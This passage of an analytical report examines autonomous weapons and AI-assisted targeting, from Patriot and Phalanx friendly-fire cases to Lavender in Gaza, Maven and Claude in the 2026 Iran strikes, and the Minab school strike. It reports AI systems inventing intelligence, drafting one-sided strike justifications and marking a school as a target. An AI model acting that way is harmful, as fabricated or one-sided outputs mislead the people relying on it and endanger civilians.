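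Bode and Watts conclude that an operator needs to understand how the system selects targets, know what is happening around it, and be able to question its output. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked all three. They had trained on generic threats rather than spotting false alarms, they could not see the wider air traffic, and the Army had taught them to trust the computer. Another minute might have saved the Tornado because its path was about to change, but extra time would help less against an error that did not resolve itself.

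Training could improve some of this. Since 2003 the Army has accepted that the system's classifications can be wrong and has taught crews how to check them. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. He supports a high degree of automation against mass missile attacks, which could overwhelm people who insisted on approving every shot.

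American law has long required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile-defense system uses lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. According to Hawley, officials consider little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" enough to meet the requirement.

Bode and Watts chose their four detailed cases because something had gone wrong. An operator who stops a mistaken launch may leave no public record, so their study cannot show how often supervision succeeds. It is still a good reason not to count a supervisor as a full safeguard on a weapon that fires within seconds. A supervisor has much more time to intervene when the weapon is a drone that circles for an hour.

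A system capable of judgment could make the supervisor's job even harder. If it made fewer errors, operators would have less practice catching them and more reason to trust the system, so they might be less likely to catch the errors it still made.

### Guns that aimed at chaff and a tow plane

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends ships at close range. On 25 February 1991, the American battleship Missouri was shelling an Iraqi-held island when it released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that draws missiles away from a ship. The frigate Jarrett was two to three miles away with its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun fired a short burst at the cloud. About four rounds hit the Missouri and one went through a bulkhead, but nobody was hurt.

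The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* calls this a malfunction, which may be the wrong word. Chaff is supposed to look like a target on radar, and if this cloud met the gun's criteria, the gun worked as its designers intended.

The official account places the burst during a real attack, in which a British destroyer shot down an Iraqi missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace for Incoming Missiles in Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that day, after another British ship reported smoke from a burning oil well as a probable missile launch. In either case, the Jarrett's crew could have taken the gun out of automatic mode while the Missouri was nearby, but they would have given up their fastest defense when they believed a missile was coming.

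Five years later, on 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri was practicing with its Phalanx west of Hawaii. An American A-6E attack aircraft was towing a target past the ship, and the gun shot down the aircraft instead. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that an American official put the target about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese official said the cable was 100 meters long. Both aviators ejected, and the Yugiri's crew rescued them.

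The Japanese inquiry found that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and that the captain had missed the error, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). Investigators had at first suspected a mechanical fault. The gun's radar could not distinguish the aircraft from the exercise target, but the officer knew which was which or could have asked. Later versions of Phalanx have cameras that show the crew what the gun is tracking.

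### Missiles that hit the wrong ship

Many anti-ship missiles fly toward an area and then use their own radar to find a ship. Their target profile can be little more than a large enough radar reflection in roughly the right place, which suits a battle in open sea far better than one near a busy coast.

In July 2016, a Taiwanese patrol ship in harbor launched a Hsiung Feng III anti-ship missile by mistake during a drill. The missile flew toward the Penghu islands and struck a fishing boat, killing the captain. The accident began when a crew member mistakenly left the launch system in combat mode, but the missile's seeker then homed in on the civilian boat, as such seekers are built to do with vessels in front of them. Because the crew had not meant to fire, nobody had chosen a target or defined an area free of civilians.

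The War Zone's *Blue On Blue* reports that in May 2020 an Iranian frigate's anti-ship missile hit the Konarak, a naval support ship that was laying targets for an exercise. Iran's navy said 19 people died. Iranian state television said the ship had not moved far enough from the target it had just placed. That account fits the missile's seeker choosing the larger of two reflections, but the crew could also have aimed at the wrong ship. Iran has not published an inquiry that would settle which happened.

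### Correct data, wrong conclusion

In one of the deadliest of these accidents, on 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. Bode and Watts reconstruct how the crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving toward them, an error that did not depend on a target profile.

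The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the captain heard that it was descending. A change of track number may explain the mix-up. Aegis had given the airliner the number 4474, then automatically changed it to 4131 and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change. The airliner also did not answer radio warnings, probably because its pilot was not listening on those channels, and the ship's crew took the silence as a sign of hostility. They fired four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar.

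Human judgment led to the right decision on one ship and the wrong one on the other, though both had the same radar data. The captain of the frigate Sides thought the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter, and the ship did not fire. Its specialists identified the civilian transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes launched its missiles.

Holding fire can also be fatal. In May 1987, the captain of the American frigate Stark did not fire on an Iraqi jet that his crew had watched for an hour, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. The Navy then loosened its rules for opening fire, and the Vincennes was operating under the new rules.

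Crews as isolated as the one that hit the Tornado later shot down two airliners. In 2014, a Buk launcher destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine, killing 298 people. The launcher appears to have been working without its usual command vehicle and search radar. In 2020, an Iranian Tor crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people. The crew had about ten seconds to decide and no working link to its superiors.

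An Iranian commander said that the Tor's operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts infer that the weapon was in manual mode, because an airliner doesn't fly enough like a cruise missile to meet the system's criteria for one. If so, a person decided to attack the airliner, and a fixed rule limited to cruise missiles would have spared it. But Bode and Watts also quote an expert who describes the Tor's automatic mode as targeting everything it does not recognize as friendly. Under that rule, the Tor could still have shot down the airliner.

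### What caused each accident

People debating autonomous weapons often cite a South African accident from October 2007, though it may not be relevant. During an exercise, a twin-barreled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun swung out of position and fired along a line of soldiers, killing nine. Early press reports raised the possibility of a computer fault, but the authorities later blamed a mechanical failure. If a broken part let the barrels swing, the gun was not responding to a sensor match, and the accident is not evidence about the safety of target profiles.

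Several of the other accidents had more than one cause, so the table gives the cause that seems most important first.

| Case | Deaths | Cause | Would better judgment in the machine have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | 2 | Correct match on the wrong object, after an identification fault | Probably, if it had information about friendly flights |
| F/A-18, 2003 | 1 | Sensor or identification fault, then a misunderstood order or mistaken confirmation | Perhaps, with a second kind of sensor |
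| Missouri, 1991 | 0 | Probably a correct match on the wrong object | Probably |
| Yugiri, 1996 | 0 | Human misjudgment, then a correct match on the wrong object | Probably, if it could tell an aircraft from a towed target |
| Hsiung Feng III, 2016 | 1 | Human error at launch, then a correct match on the wrong object | Perhaps, by refusing to launch or turning away |
| Konarak, 2020 | 19 | Not established | Unknown |
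| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | Human misjudgment | Probably, as an adviser to the crew |
| South African gun, 2007 | 9 | Probably mechanical failure | Probably not |

("Correct match" here means that the object really met the weapon's criteria, although it was not a lawful or intended target.)

In most of these cases, better judgment would have required better information. A Patriot computer that could reason about context might have recognized that the Tornado was descending toward a friendly air base along a published route, and that nearly everything in the sky was friendly. But because the battery was missing communications equipment, the computer would also have lacked information from outside the battery. In the F/A-18's case, a system capable of judgment might also have fired if it had received only the false track.

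Simpler changes could have prevented several of the accidents. A camera on the Yugiri's gun or a call to the pilot might have prevented that one. The Hsiung Feng III could have had a lock that kept a live missile from launching during a drill. All of these changes would keep the simple target profile and either add a check or tighten the limits on when and where the weapon can fire.

The case for machine judgment is strongest for Iran Air 655, where the machine would have acted as an adviser. Software that alerted the captain that the aircraft was climbing would have contradicted the crew's most damaging error, the report that it was descending. The software would have needed only to check what people were saying against the radar, not to understand the law of war. It is less certain that a captain under fire would have listened.

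### Two errors in eleven shots

Like the field records of mines and drones, these cases show that particular failures can happen, but not how often. Inquiries rarely examine the occasions when a gun tracked a friendly aircraft and its operator switched it off without incident. *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (Defense-Aerospace, 2025) reports that the American cruiser shot down one US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea in December 2024 and narrowly missed another, killing no one. Without a count of the aircraft that crews identified correctly, nobody can tell from this incident whether identification has improved since 2003.

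Patriot's month in Iraq is a partial exception because the totals are public. Two of its 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 percent. The rate was about one in 20,000 when measured against the 41,000 sorties flown. Both figures are correct, and they differ so much because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, much as civilian objects outnumbered lawful targets in the earlier district example.

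If Patriot still hit all nine missiles, it would have needed to make fewer than one error in about 450,000 sorties for 99 percent of its engagements to be correct. That standard is very demanding for any classifier, simple or sophisticated, which is a reason to prefer safe corridors. This calculation also supports Scharre's warning that a tiny error rate can do real harm at scale.

Two accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could plausibly have been several times higher or lower. The 18 percent also applies only to that war, because it depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired 9,000 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all and made the same two errors, about 0.02 percent of its engagements would have been wrong, but the same three people would have died.

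## Field records of AI-assisted targeting and AI-guided drones

As of December 2026, no publicly known weapon weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage by itself, so no combat record can show how well one would do it. Armed forces do use two related technologies. Some drones recognize targets with trained classifiers, and their use in combat tests machine perception. Decision-support systems suggest and rank targets for people, and their record shows what armed forces do when software lets them find targets faster.

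### A drone attack in Libya

In March 2020, forces allied with Libya's UN-recognized government drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli. A UN Panel of Experts reported a year later that drones had hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The panel named the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, as an example of the autonomous weapons involved, in a passage reproduced in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the panel wrote that users had programmed these weapons to attack without a data link to an operator, and called this a "true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

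KPBS (2021) pointed out that the panel had not established that an autonomous weapon killed anyone. The panel listed the Kargu-2 with uncrewed aircraft and other loitering munitions, without tying any of them to a particular strike. The Kargu-2 can fly under manual control, and although it can attack without a data link to its operator, it may have had one that day. To show that a Kargu-2 had killed someone autonomously, investigators would have needed to match a victim to a drone's wreckage and recover a record of how that drone chose its target.

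Even a confirmed case would provide little evidence about whether the drones could distinguish lawful targets from people protected from attack. Retreating soldiers are lawful targets unless they surrender or are out of the fight, and the panel does not indicate in this passage whether the drones could have detected a surrender.

### What the software does in Ukraine

Drone pilots in Ukraine often lose their video link to jamming shortly before impact, so engineers have given the software more of the final approach. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that both sides used machine learning for limited tasks, such as holding a lock on a target, and had not reached full autonomy. People often call all of these drones "AI drones", but the person's part varies a great deal:

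| What the person does | What the software does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one object on the video | Steers the drone into that object, even if the link fails | The lock slips to another object, or the target surrenders in the last seconds |
| Accepts or rejects a suggestion | Detects objects and marks them on the screen | The person trusts a wrong label |
| Sets an area and types of target before launch | Searches, chooses and attacks | Anything in the area that resembles the target type can match |

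Only the type of drone in the last row clearly fits the definition of an autonomous weapon system. The Bumblebee, built by a venture backed by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, is the type in the first row. A person points it at a target and it can finish the attack alone, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), which summarizes New York Times reporting.

It has become harder to tell from outside whether a drone's software only detects targets or also chooses them. A user quoted by Radio Liberty's Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив»* (2026), praised software that spots a target a kilometer away, before the pilot can see it, and guides the drone with a box on the screen. A pilot who cannot see the target has little basis for rejecting the software's suggestion. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, discusses Russia's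 V2U drone, which Ukrainian military intelligence described in 2025 as able to search for and select targets by itself. But *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, reports that AI still could not fully replace the operator in September 2026.

### Higher hit rates

The most widely quoted figures come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by CSIS, a Washington think tank. According to the report, 10 to 20 percent of drones successfully engage their targets without autonomous navigation, and 70 to 80 percent do with it. CSIS describes this as a three- to fourfold improvement, which fits a starting rate of 20 percent. From 10 percent, the improvement would be seven- to eightfold.

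Much of the gain comes from no longer needing a stable link and a skilled pilot. CSIS adds that precision is not very high, and that Ukrainian forces expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius" of the target. That may be precise enough for striking a truck on an empty road but too imprecise if the truck is parked outside a shop.

These figures don't come from a controlled trial. Crews and manufacturers see most of the results, and manufacturers have a financial interest in high hit rates. Better crews may also get the newer drones first, which would make the software look more effective than it is. Most importantly, a hit rate doesn't measure whether the target was lawful, so a drone guided into an ambulance would count as a hit.

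Higher hit rates could still protect civilians, because fewer jammed drones would crash with live warheads. Suppose a unit wants to hit ten vehicles. It needs about 67 drones at a 15 percent success rate, of which 57 miss, but only about 13 at a 75 percent rate, of which 3 miss. The unit could also keep launching 67 drones and hit 50 vehicles. If one in twenty of the vehicles hit is a civilian vehicle that was misidentified, wrongful hits rise from an average of 0.5 to 2.5, while stray drones fall from 57 to 17. The net effect on civilians then depends on where the stray drones would have landed and who was in the vehicles.

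Longer recognition ranges have a similar double effect. CSIS reports that they had grown from 300 meters to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions. A drone that locks on from 1 km away and flies at 100 km/h takes 36 seconds to arrive. A soldier could raise his hands in surrender in that time, but if jamming has cut the drone's link to its operator, nobody can call off the attack.

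CSIS also says the software can recognize decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but that its models need constant updates to keep up with the enemy. In October 2026, LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) covered the continuing debate over whether decoys can mislead AI guidance and reported that the use of AI-equipped drones was growing. Updating a classifier every few weeks may help an army recognize more decoys, but someone has to test each new version.

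### Three deaths attributed to a Russian drone

*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026), published by Euromaidan Press in August 2026, reports what may be the clearest case so far of a drone selecting and killing people without an operator's approval. Euromaidan Press classed the attack as a strike on civilians. In the wreckage, Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer suited to running AI. They could read the code of its recognition software because it was unencrypted.

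That code is good evidence of what the drone could do. To establish what happened in the last seconds, investigators would also need a flight log or some other sign that no operator was steering. The account comes from one side in the war, and no outside source has confirmed it.

The case also shows that reading a weapon's software reveals only some of what it would attack. Investigators can read the list of target types, and perhaps the confidence level at which the program attacks. But if the program recognizes a "vehicle" with a trained classifier, the code won't reveal which civilian cars would match.

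The UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone operators had deliberately killed civilians in and around Kherson. The operators had live video of the people they attacked, so poor identification was not the problem. Human control did not prevent the killings, and a drone better at identifying civilians would not necessarily have prevented them either, because its users may not have wanted it to spare civilians.

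### Lavender and the Gospel

In Gaza, software has reportedly suggested targets on a much larger scale, with people deciding whether to strike. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described two Israeli systems in +972 Magazine in November 2023 and April 2024. The Gospel suggests buildings to attack, and Lavender suggests people.

For his article on Lavender, Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. It had learned from data on known members, and its clues included frequently changing phones and being in a messaging group with a known militant. At its peak, it marked as many as 37,000 men as suspected militants.

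About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, the army checked several hundred of Lavender's suggestions by hand, found about 90 percent of them correct, and approved the system for wide use. If a 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. The officers said the people wrongly flagged included police and civil defense workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone.

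The real error rate could be higher or lower, because the army checked Lavender against its own intelligence, which can also be wrong. It checked whether each man belonged to an armed group, not whether he was a lawful target. The officers said the army could also lower the score needed to put a man on the list when it wanted more targets, and an error rate measured at one threshold does not hold at a lower one.

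Officers told Abraham they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to make sure the target was a man. At that speed, one person could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. The check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man using his militant brother's phone.

They also said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each low-ranking militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander. In December 2024, The New York Times independently reported that an order issued on the first day of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike.

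This policy could matter far more than Lavender's error rate. If an army strikes 100 people on such a list, 10 of them wrongly marked, and each strike kills 15 bystanders, the lower of the two reported limits, then 10 wrongly marked people and 1,500 bystanders die. Halving the error rate would spare 5 wrongly marked people, while lowering the limit to 5 would spare 1,000 bystanders. Real strikes would often kill fewer bystanders than the limit allowed, but the limit would still matter more than the classifier unless the usual number killed was very small.

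The Israeli army denied the central claims. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. It has not published records that would let outsiders compare the two accounts. Six people describing the same procedure are better evidence than one, but readers do not know their names or how much of the operation each of them saw.

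### A language model in the strikes on Iran

When the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, its forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, a decision-support system. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) explains that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture. It also suggests which unit could strike a target and with what munition. Since late 2024, Maven had included Anthropic's language model Claude, which commanders could use to produce and rank target lists.

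Accounts differ on how much Claude contributed. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) adds that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

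Of these tasks, drafting the reasons for an attack comes closest to judgment. Such a draft might help a lawyer find a gap in the reasoning. But software that always drafts reasons in favor speeds up approval without making the attack more lawful. The same model would be more useful if it also drafted the best case against each strike.

According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he didn't know whether or how the military had used the company's model to select targets. The Pentagon had already barred the company by then, after a dispute over the military uses of its models.

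Official statements emphasized speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that AI tools let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", as Klare reports. The military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The White House called all of them legitimate, but reporters documented damage to civilian sites.

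Livingstone also cites figures showing that Maven recognized objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad conditions. Bloomberg first published these figures in 2024, so they may badly understate what Maven could do two years later. The drop in bad conditions is still an example of a failure that would not show in an overall average.

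### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 dead.

A Tomahawk flies to a place that people have chosen, so the mistake happened when someone put the site on the target list, not when a weapon matched the school to a target profile. Early reports blamed people. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post story, described a probable intelligence error on the target list. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that the compound had probably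 been on a list that analysts had built over decades.

*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes a fuller account that Bloomberg published in September, drawn from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Military databases listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. By about 2017, the school had separate entrances and was walled off from the neighboring base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

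Staff then entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions, although the officials could not explain why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

The March and September accounts can both be right, because a human error could have put the wrong label in the database and trust in Maven could have discouraged people from looking for the error. But the two accounts don't establish that the strike would not have happened without AI. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites reporting that the military had not necessarily used the Claude-powered part of Maven for this attack. In May, Klare called AI's role unclear.

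An investigator gave the military a first version of the Pentagon's report in April, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent, and Central Command then held on to it. The Pentagon still had not published the report in late October. Without it, outsiders cannot see what Maven displayed, who looked at the display or how long they spent reviewing the site.

The UN mission, which examined the law rather than the software, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at and that the damage was not a side effect of the attack on the base. Civil society organizations cited in the mission's report thought the most likely cause was a failure to verify the target,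 including the use of outdated intelligence, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026). The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

By the mission's reasoning, the failure breached the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, so checking would have taken very little effort.

### Would better software have spotted the school?

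Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search or a comparison of old and new satellite images could have revealed the school. The military already had software that compares images, but people normally requested that check only after noticing something odd, so nobody would have had a reason to request it for a site that looked correct in the file.

A test published in November 2026 makes his argument less convincing. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, ran simulated trials in which Claude Opus 5.5 labeled a primary school in Iran a military target 69 to 72 percent of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). That model is newer than any model the military could have used in February.

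The meaning of the result depends on what information the model had. If the model relied on a file with a wrong label, it made the same mistake as the analysts, and the remedy is to make it check the file against other sources. If it detected a playground and still marked the building, the problem is worse. In either case, adding a capable model would not have been enough to protect the school.

The model did not mark the school in about three trials out of ten, so repeating the assessment could be an easy safeguard. If an army ran it five times and the runs were independent, at least one would disagree with the others about 83 percent of the time, and a person could then investigate. Some lawful targets would also produce disagreement, so the army would have to accept delays.

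After the strike, Central Command and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still cannot correct the military's main databases by itself. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. This is the most direct report of AI preventing such errors, but it doesn't include the number of anomalies, and the source may have an interest in Palantir's reputation.

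AI can also put false information into the process. Torpey describes a special operations analyst whose chatbot invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. The American military nearly boarded the ship. A search for old records would not have caught the claim, because it was new.

### More care or more targets

When software shortens the work on a target from hours to minutes, commanders can use the saved time to check targets or to find more. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system had produced 100 in one day. In Iran, Maven reduced hours of work on target lists to minutes, and the pace of the first day left less time for additional confirmation.

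The Pentagon had cut the staff who might have used that time. Torpey reports that its teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the launch. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift would have had 29 seconds for each. Ten people would have had nearly five minutes, enough to look up an address on a map. Much of the target list existed before the war, so a larger team could also have started months earlier.

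Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* concludes that the pattern so far is more attacks with "scant human evaluation". Gaza and Iran fit this pattern, but that doesn't prove AI caused the increase. Both governments wanted very intense bombing campaigns and might have accepted weaker checks even without AI, as armies have bombed cities heavily without it before. The evidence supports the narrower claim that AI removed a practical limit on the number of targets and neither government set a deliberate limit in its place.

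Supporters of military AI reasonably reply that if software identifies targets more accurately, refusing to use it could lead to more deaths, even if some armies use it badly. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which still crash but have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. The reduction in stray drones in Ukraine would be one example of this benefit, if the reported hit rates are right, and Maven's new checks may become another.

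The comparison with cars depends on data that armies don't publish. Car companies and regulators can count crashes and miles driven. No army has released the number of targets its software suggested, how many its staff rejected and how many turned out to be civilian, so outsiders can't tell whether AI has reduced civilian harm per strike. Albergotti himself warns that automation could make deadly errors on a large scale.

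Commanders could decide in advance to limit the number of new targets a day to what reviewers can handle, or to pause a strike until someone resolves any inconsistency Maven flags. Either rule would mean an attacker hits fewer targets on the first day of a war, when commanders least want to wait because surprise makes speed most valuable.

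## What governments, the Red Cross and AI developers have argued

Armies keep most of their counts of strikes and mistakes secret. Government delegates who debate autonomous weapons in Geneva may know of test results and combat reports that outsiders can't see, so their statements are worth treating as expert testimony. But the delegates speak for states that build these weapons, fear them or want to ban them. The ICRC, campaign groups and AI companies also have their own knowledge and interests.

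### Benefits claimed by the United States and Russia

The United States' 2018 working paper, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes five ways autonomy could reduce civilian harm. Munitions could destroy or deactivate themselves. Software could make commanders more aware of civilians on the battlefield and help them estimate the effects of an attack. Weapons could identify, track and engage targets more accurately. Machines could also take some of the risks that lead soldiers to open fire quickly in self-defense.

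None of these benefits requires a weapon that assesses whether an attack is lawful. A timer can disable a mine, decision-support systems can warn commanders about civilians, and a remotely controlled robot can wait for an enemy to shoot first. The paper therefore supports automating particular tasks more than it supports building weapons capable of judgment. It also describes what technology could do, and the actual record is mixed. Investigators in Yemen had already found Skeets that failed to self-destruct, and Maven, which gives commanders a fuller picture of the battlefield, later recommended the school at Minab as a target.

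American delegates have also opposed any fixed standard of human control. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), they argue that existing law already demands human judgment where it matters most, that a fixed standard would hold back American forces against enemies who ignore it, and that people remain accountable throughout a weapon's life. In March 2026 the delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

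The argument about enemies may be right, but it concerns military effectiveness, not civilian safety. Accountability determines who answers for a wrongful strike, and it reduces such strikes only if the prospect of punishment makes people more careful.

The American position rests on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. The 2023 version was still the basis of US policy in May 2026, when the Lieber Institute published its analysis. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it also requires realistic testing and legal review. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the setting, so a counter-drone system under heavy attack may need less human input than a loitering munition in a city.

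That example fits the earlier false-match formula, because a city contains far more civilian objects that could match. But "appropriate" is so flexible that outsiders would struggle to show that a commander had chosen the wrong level. In their analysis, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani are fairly sympathetic to the American approach, but they warn that without stronger safeguards it could become more formal than substantive.

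Russia has made a bolder claim with less support. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce harmful effects. He gave no example or figure. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. Russia also has an interest in avoiding restrictions because it uses AI-guided drones in Ukraine. A UN commission found that Russian drone operators there had deliberately killed civilians. The statement is therefore very weak evidence about the weapons, though it is good evidence of what Russia will accept in a treaty.

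### Limits proposed by the Red Cross and campaigners

The ICRC works among the victims of war and has no weapons to sell or defend. It has a professional interest in stronger humanitarian rules, and it knows more about what weapons do to people than about the error rate of a particular weapon's seeker.

In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) asked the expert group to add its two main limits to the draft. These would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict all others to military objectives by nature. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a campaign paper published that month, warns that users "likely will not know who or what will be struck". Readers can check this claim without secret data because it follows from how target profiles work, but it doesn't establish how often the weapons will strike civilians or civilian objects.

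The ICRC's delegate in Geneva was more moderate than its campaign paper might suggest. She said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself.

Like the ICRC, campaign groups want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 270 organizations, wants a treaty that prohibits these weapons and any that inherently operate without meaningful human control, and that regulates all other autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch, one of its founders. The campaign's objection to "digital dehumanization", in which a machine reduces a person to data and uses those data to decide whether to use force, would apply even to a more accurate weapon.

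Article 36, which belongs to the same coalition, has likewise proposed banning target profiles that represent people. The ban would be fairly easy to apply to a mine whose fuze responds to a person's weight. It would be harder to apply to a weapon with a trained classifier, because its makers could describe the target as "a vehicle" even if the weapon fires at the people inside or beside it.

Campaigners have investigated the damage that weapons such as the CBU-105 did in villages, so they have knowledge that many diplomats lack. But they mainly see cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show whether a more capable weapon would cause less harm.

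### Which weapons the rules would cover

Much of the argument can depend on how governments define the weapons in question. In 2017 British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction". Under that definition, neither a mine nor a Harpy is autonomous. China told the expert group in 2018 that the weapons of concern should be defined by five features: they are lethal, act without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that take them beyond what people expect.

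Rules based on either definition would treat advanced machines as the danger and exclude most existing weapons. Rules based on China's definition would also exclude most future weapons, including any that can exercise judgment but have an off switch. Broad definitions such as the ICRC's cover every weapon whose sensors trigger force without human intervention, so they draw attention to where and how armies use even the simplest weapons.

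| Definition | Pressure mine | Harpy | Judgment-capable weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| British doctrine, 2017 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| China, 2018 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if it also kills indiscriminately and nobody can stop it |
| ICRC | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Expert group, 2026 | Arguable | Covered | Covered |

Directive 3000.09 exempts mines, the autonomous weapons with by far the most recorded victims. The exemption is practical, since mines have their own rules, but someone who read only the directive could think that autonomy became a safety problem when computers arrived.

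States with narrow definitions also reasonably worry that a treaty aimed at future robots could disarm navy ships that rely on missile-defense guns. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament program that monitors the talks, says many delegations replied in September 2025 that covering a weapon would not mean prohibiting it, and that states could exempt particular types later.

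The expert group finally agreed on a fairly broad definition. As quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), it covers weapons and technology that together are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results and without an operator intervening. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, recorded that "capable" applies to the whole definition. The group considered proposals based on a system's intended purpose or main function but did not adopt them.

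The definition therefore covers a loitering munition sold with an operator in control if it has a dormant ability to choose and attack targets alone, even if the buyer promises never to use that ability. Under a test based on intended purpose, coverage would have depended on how the manufacturer marketed the weapon.

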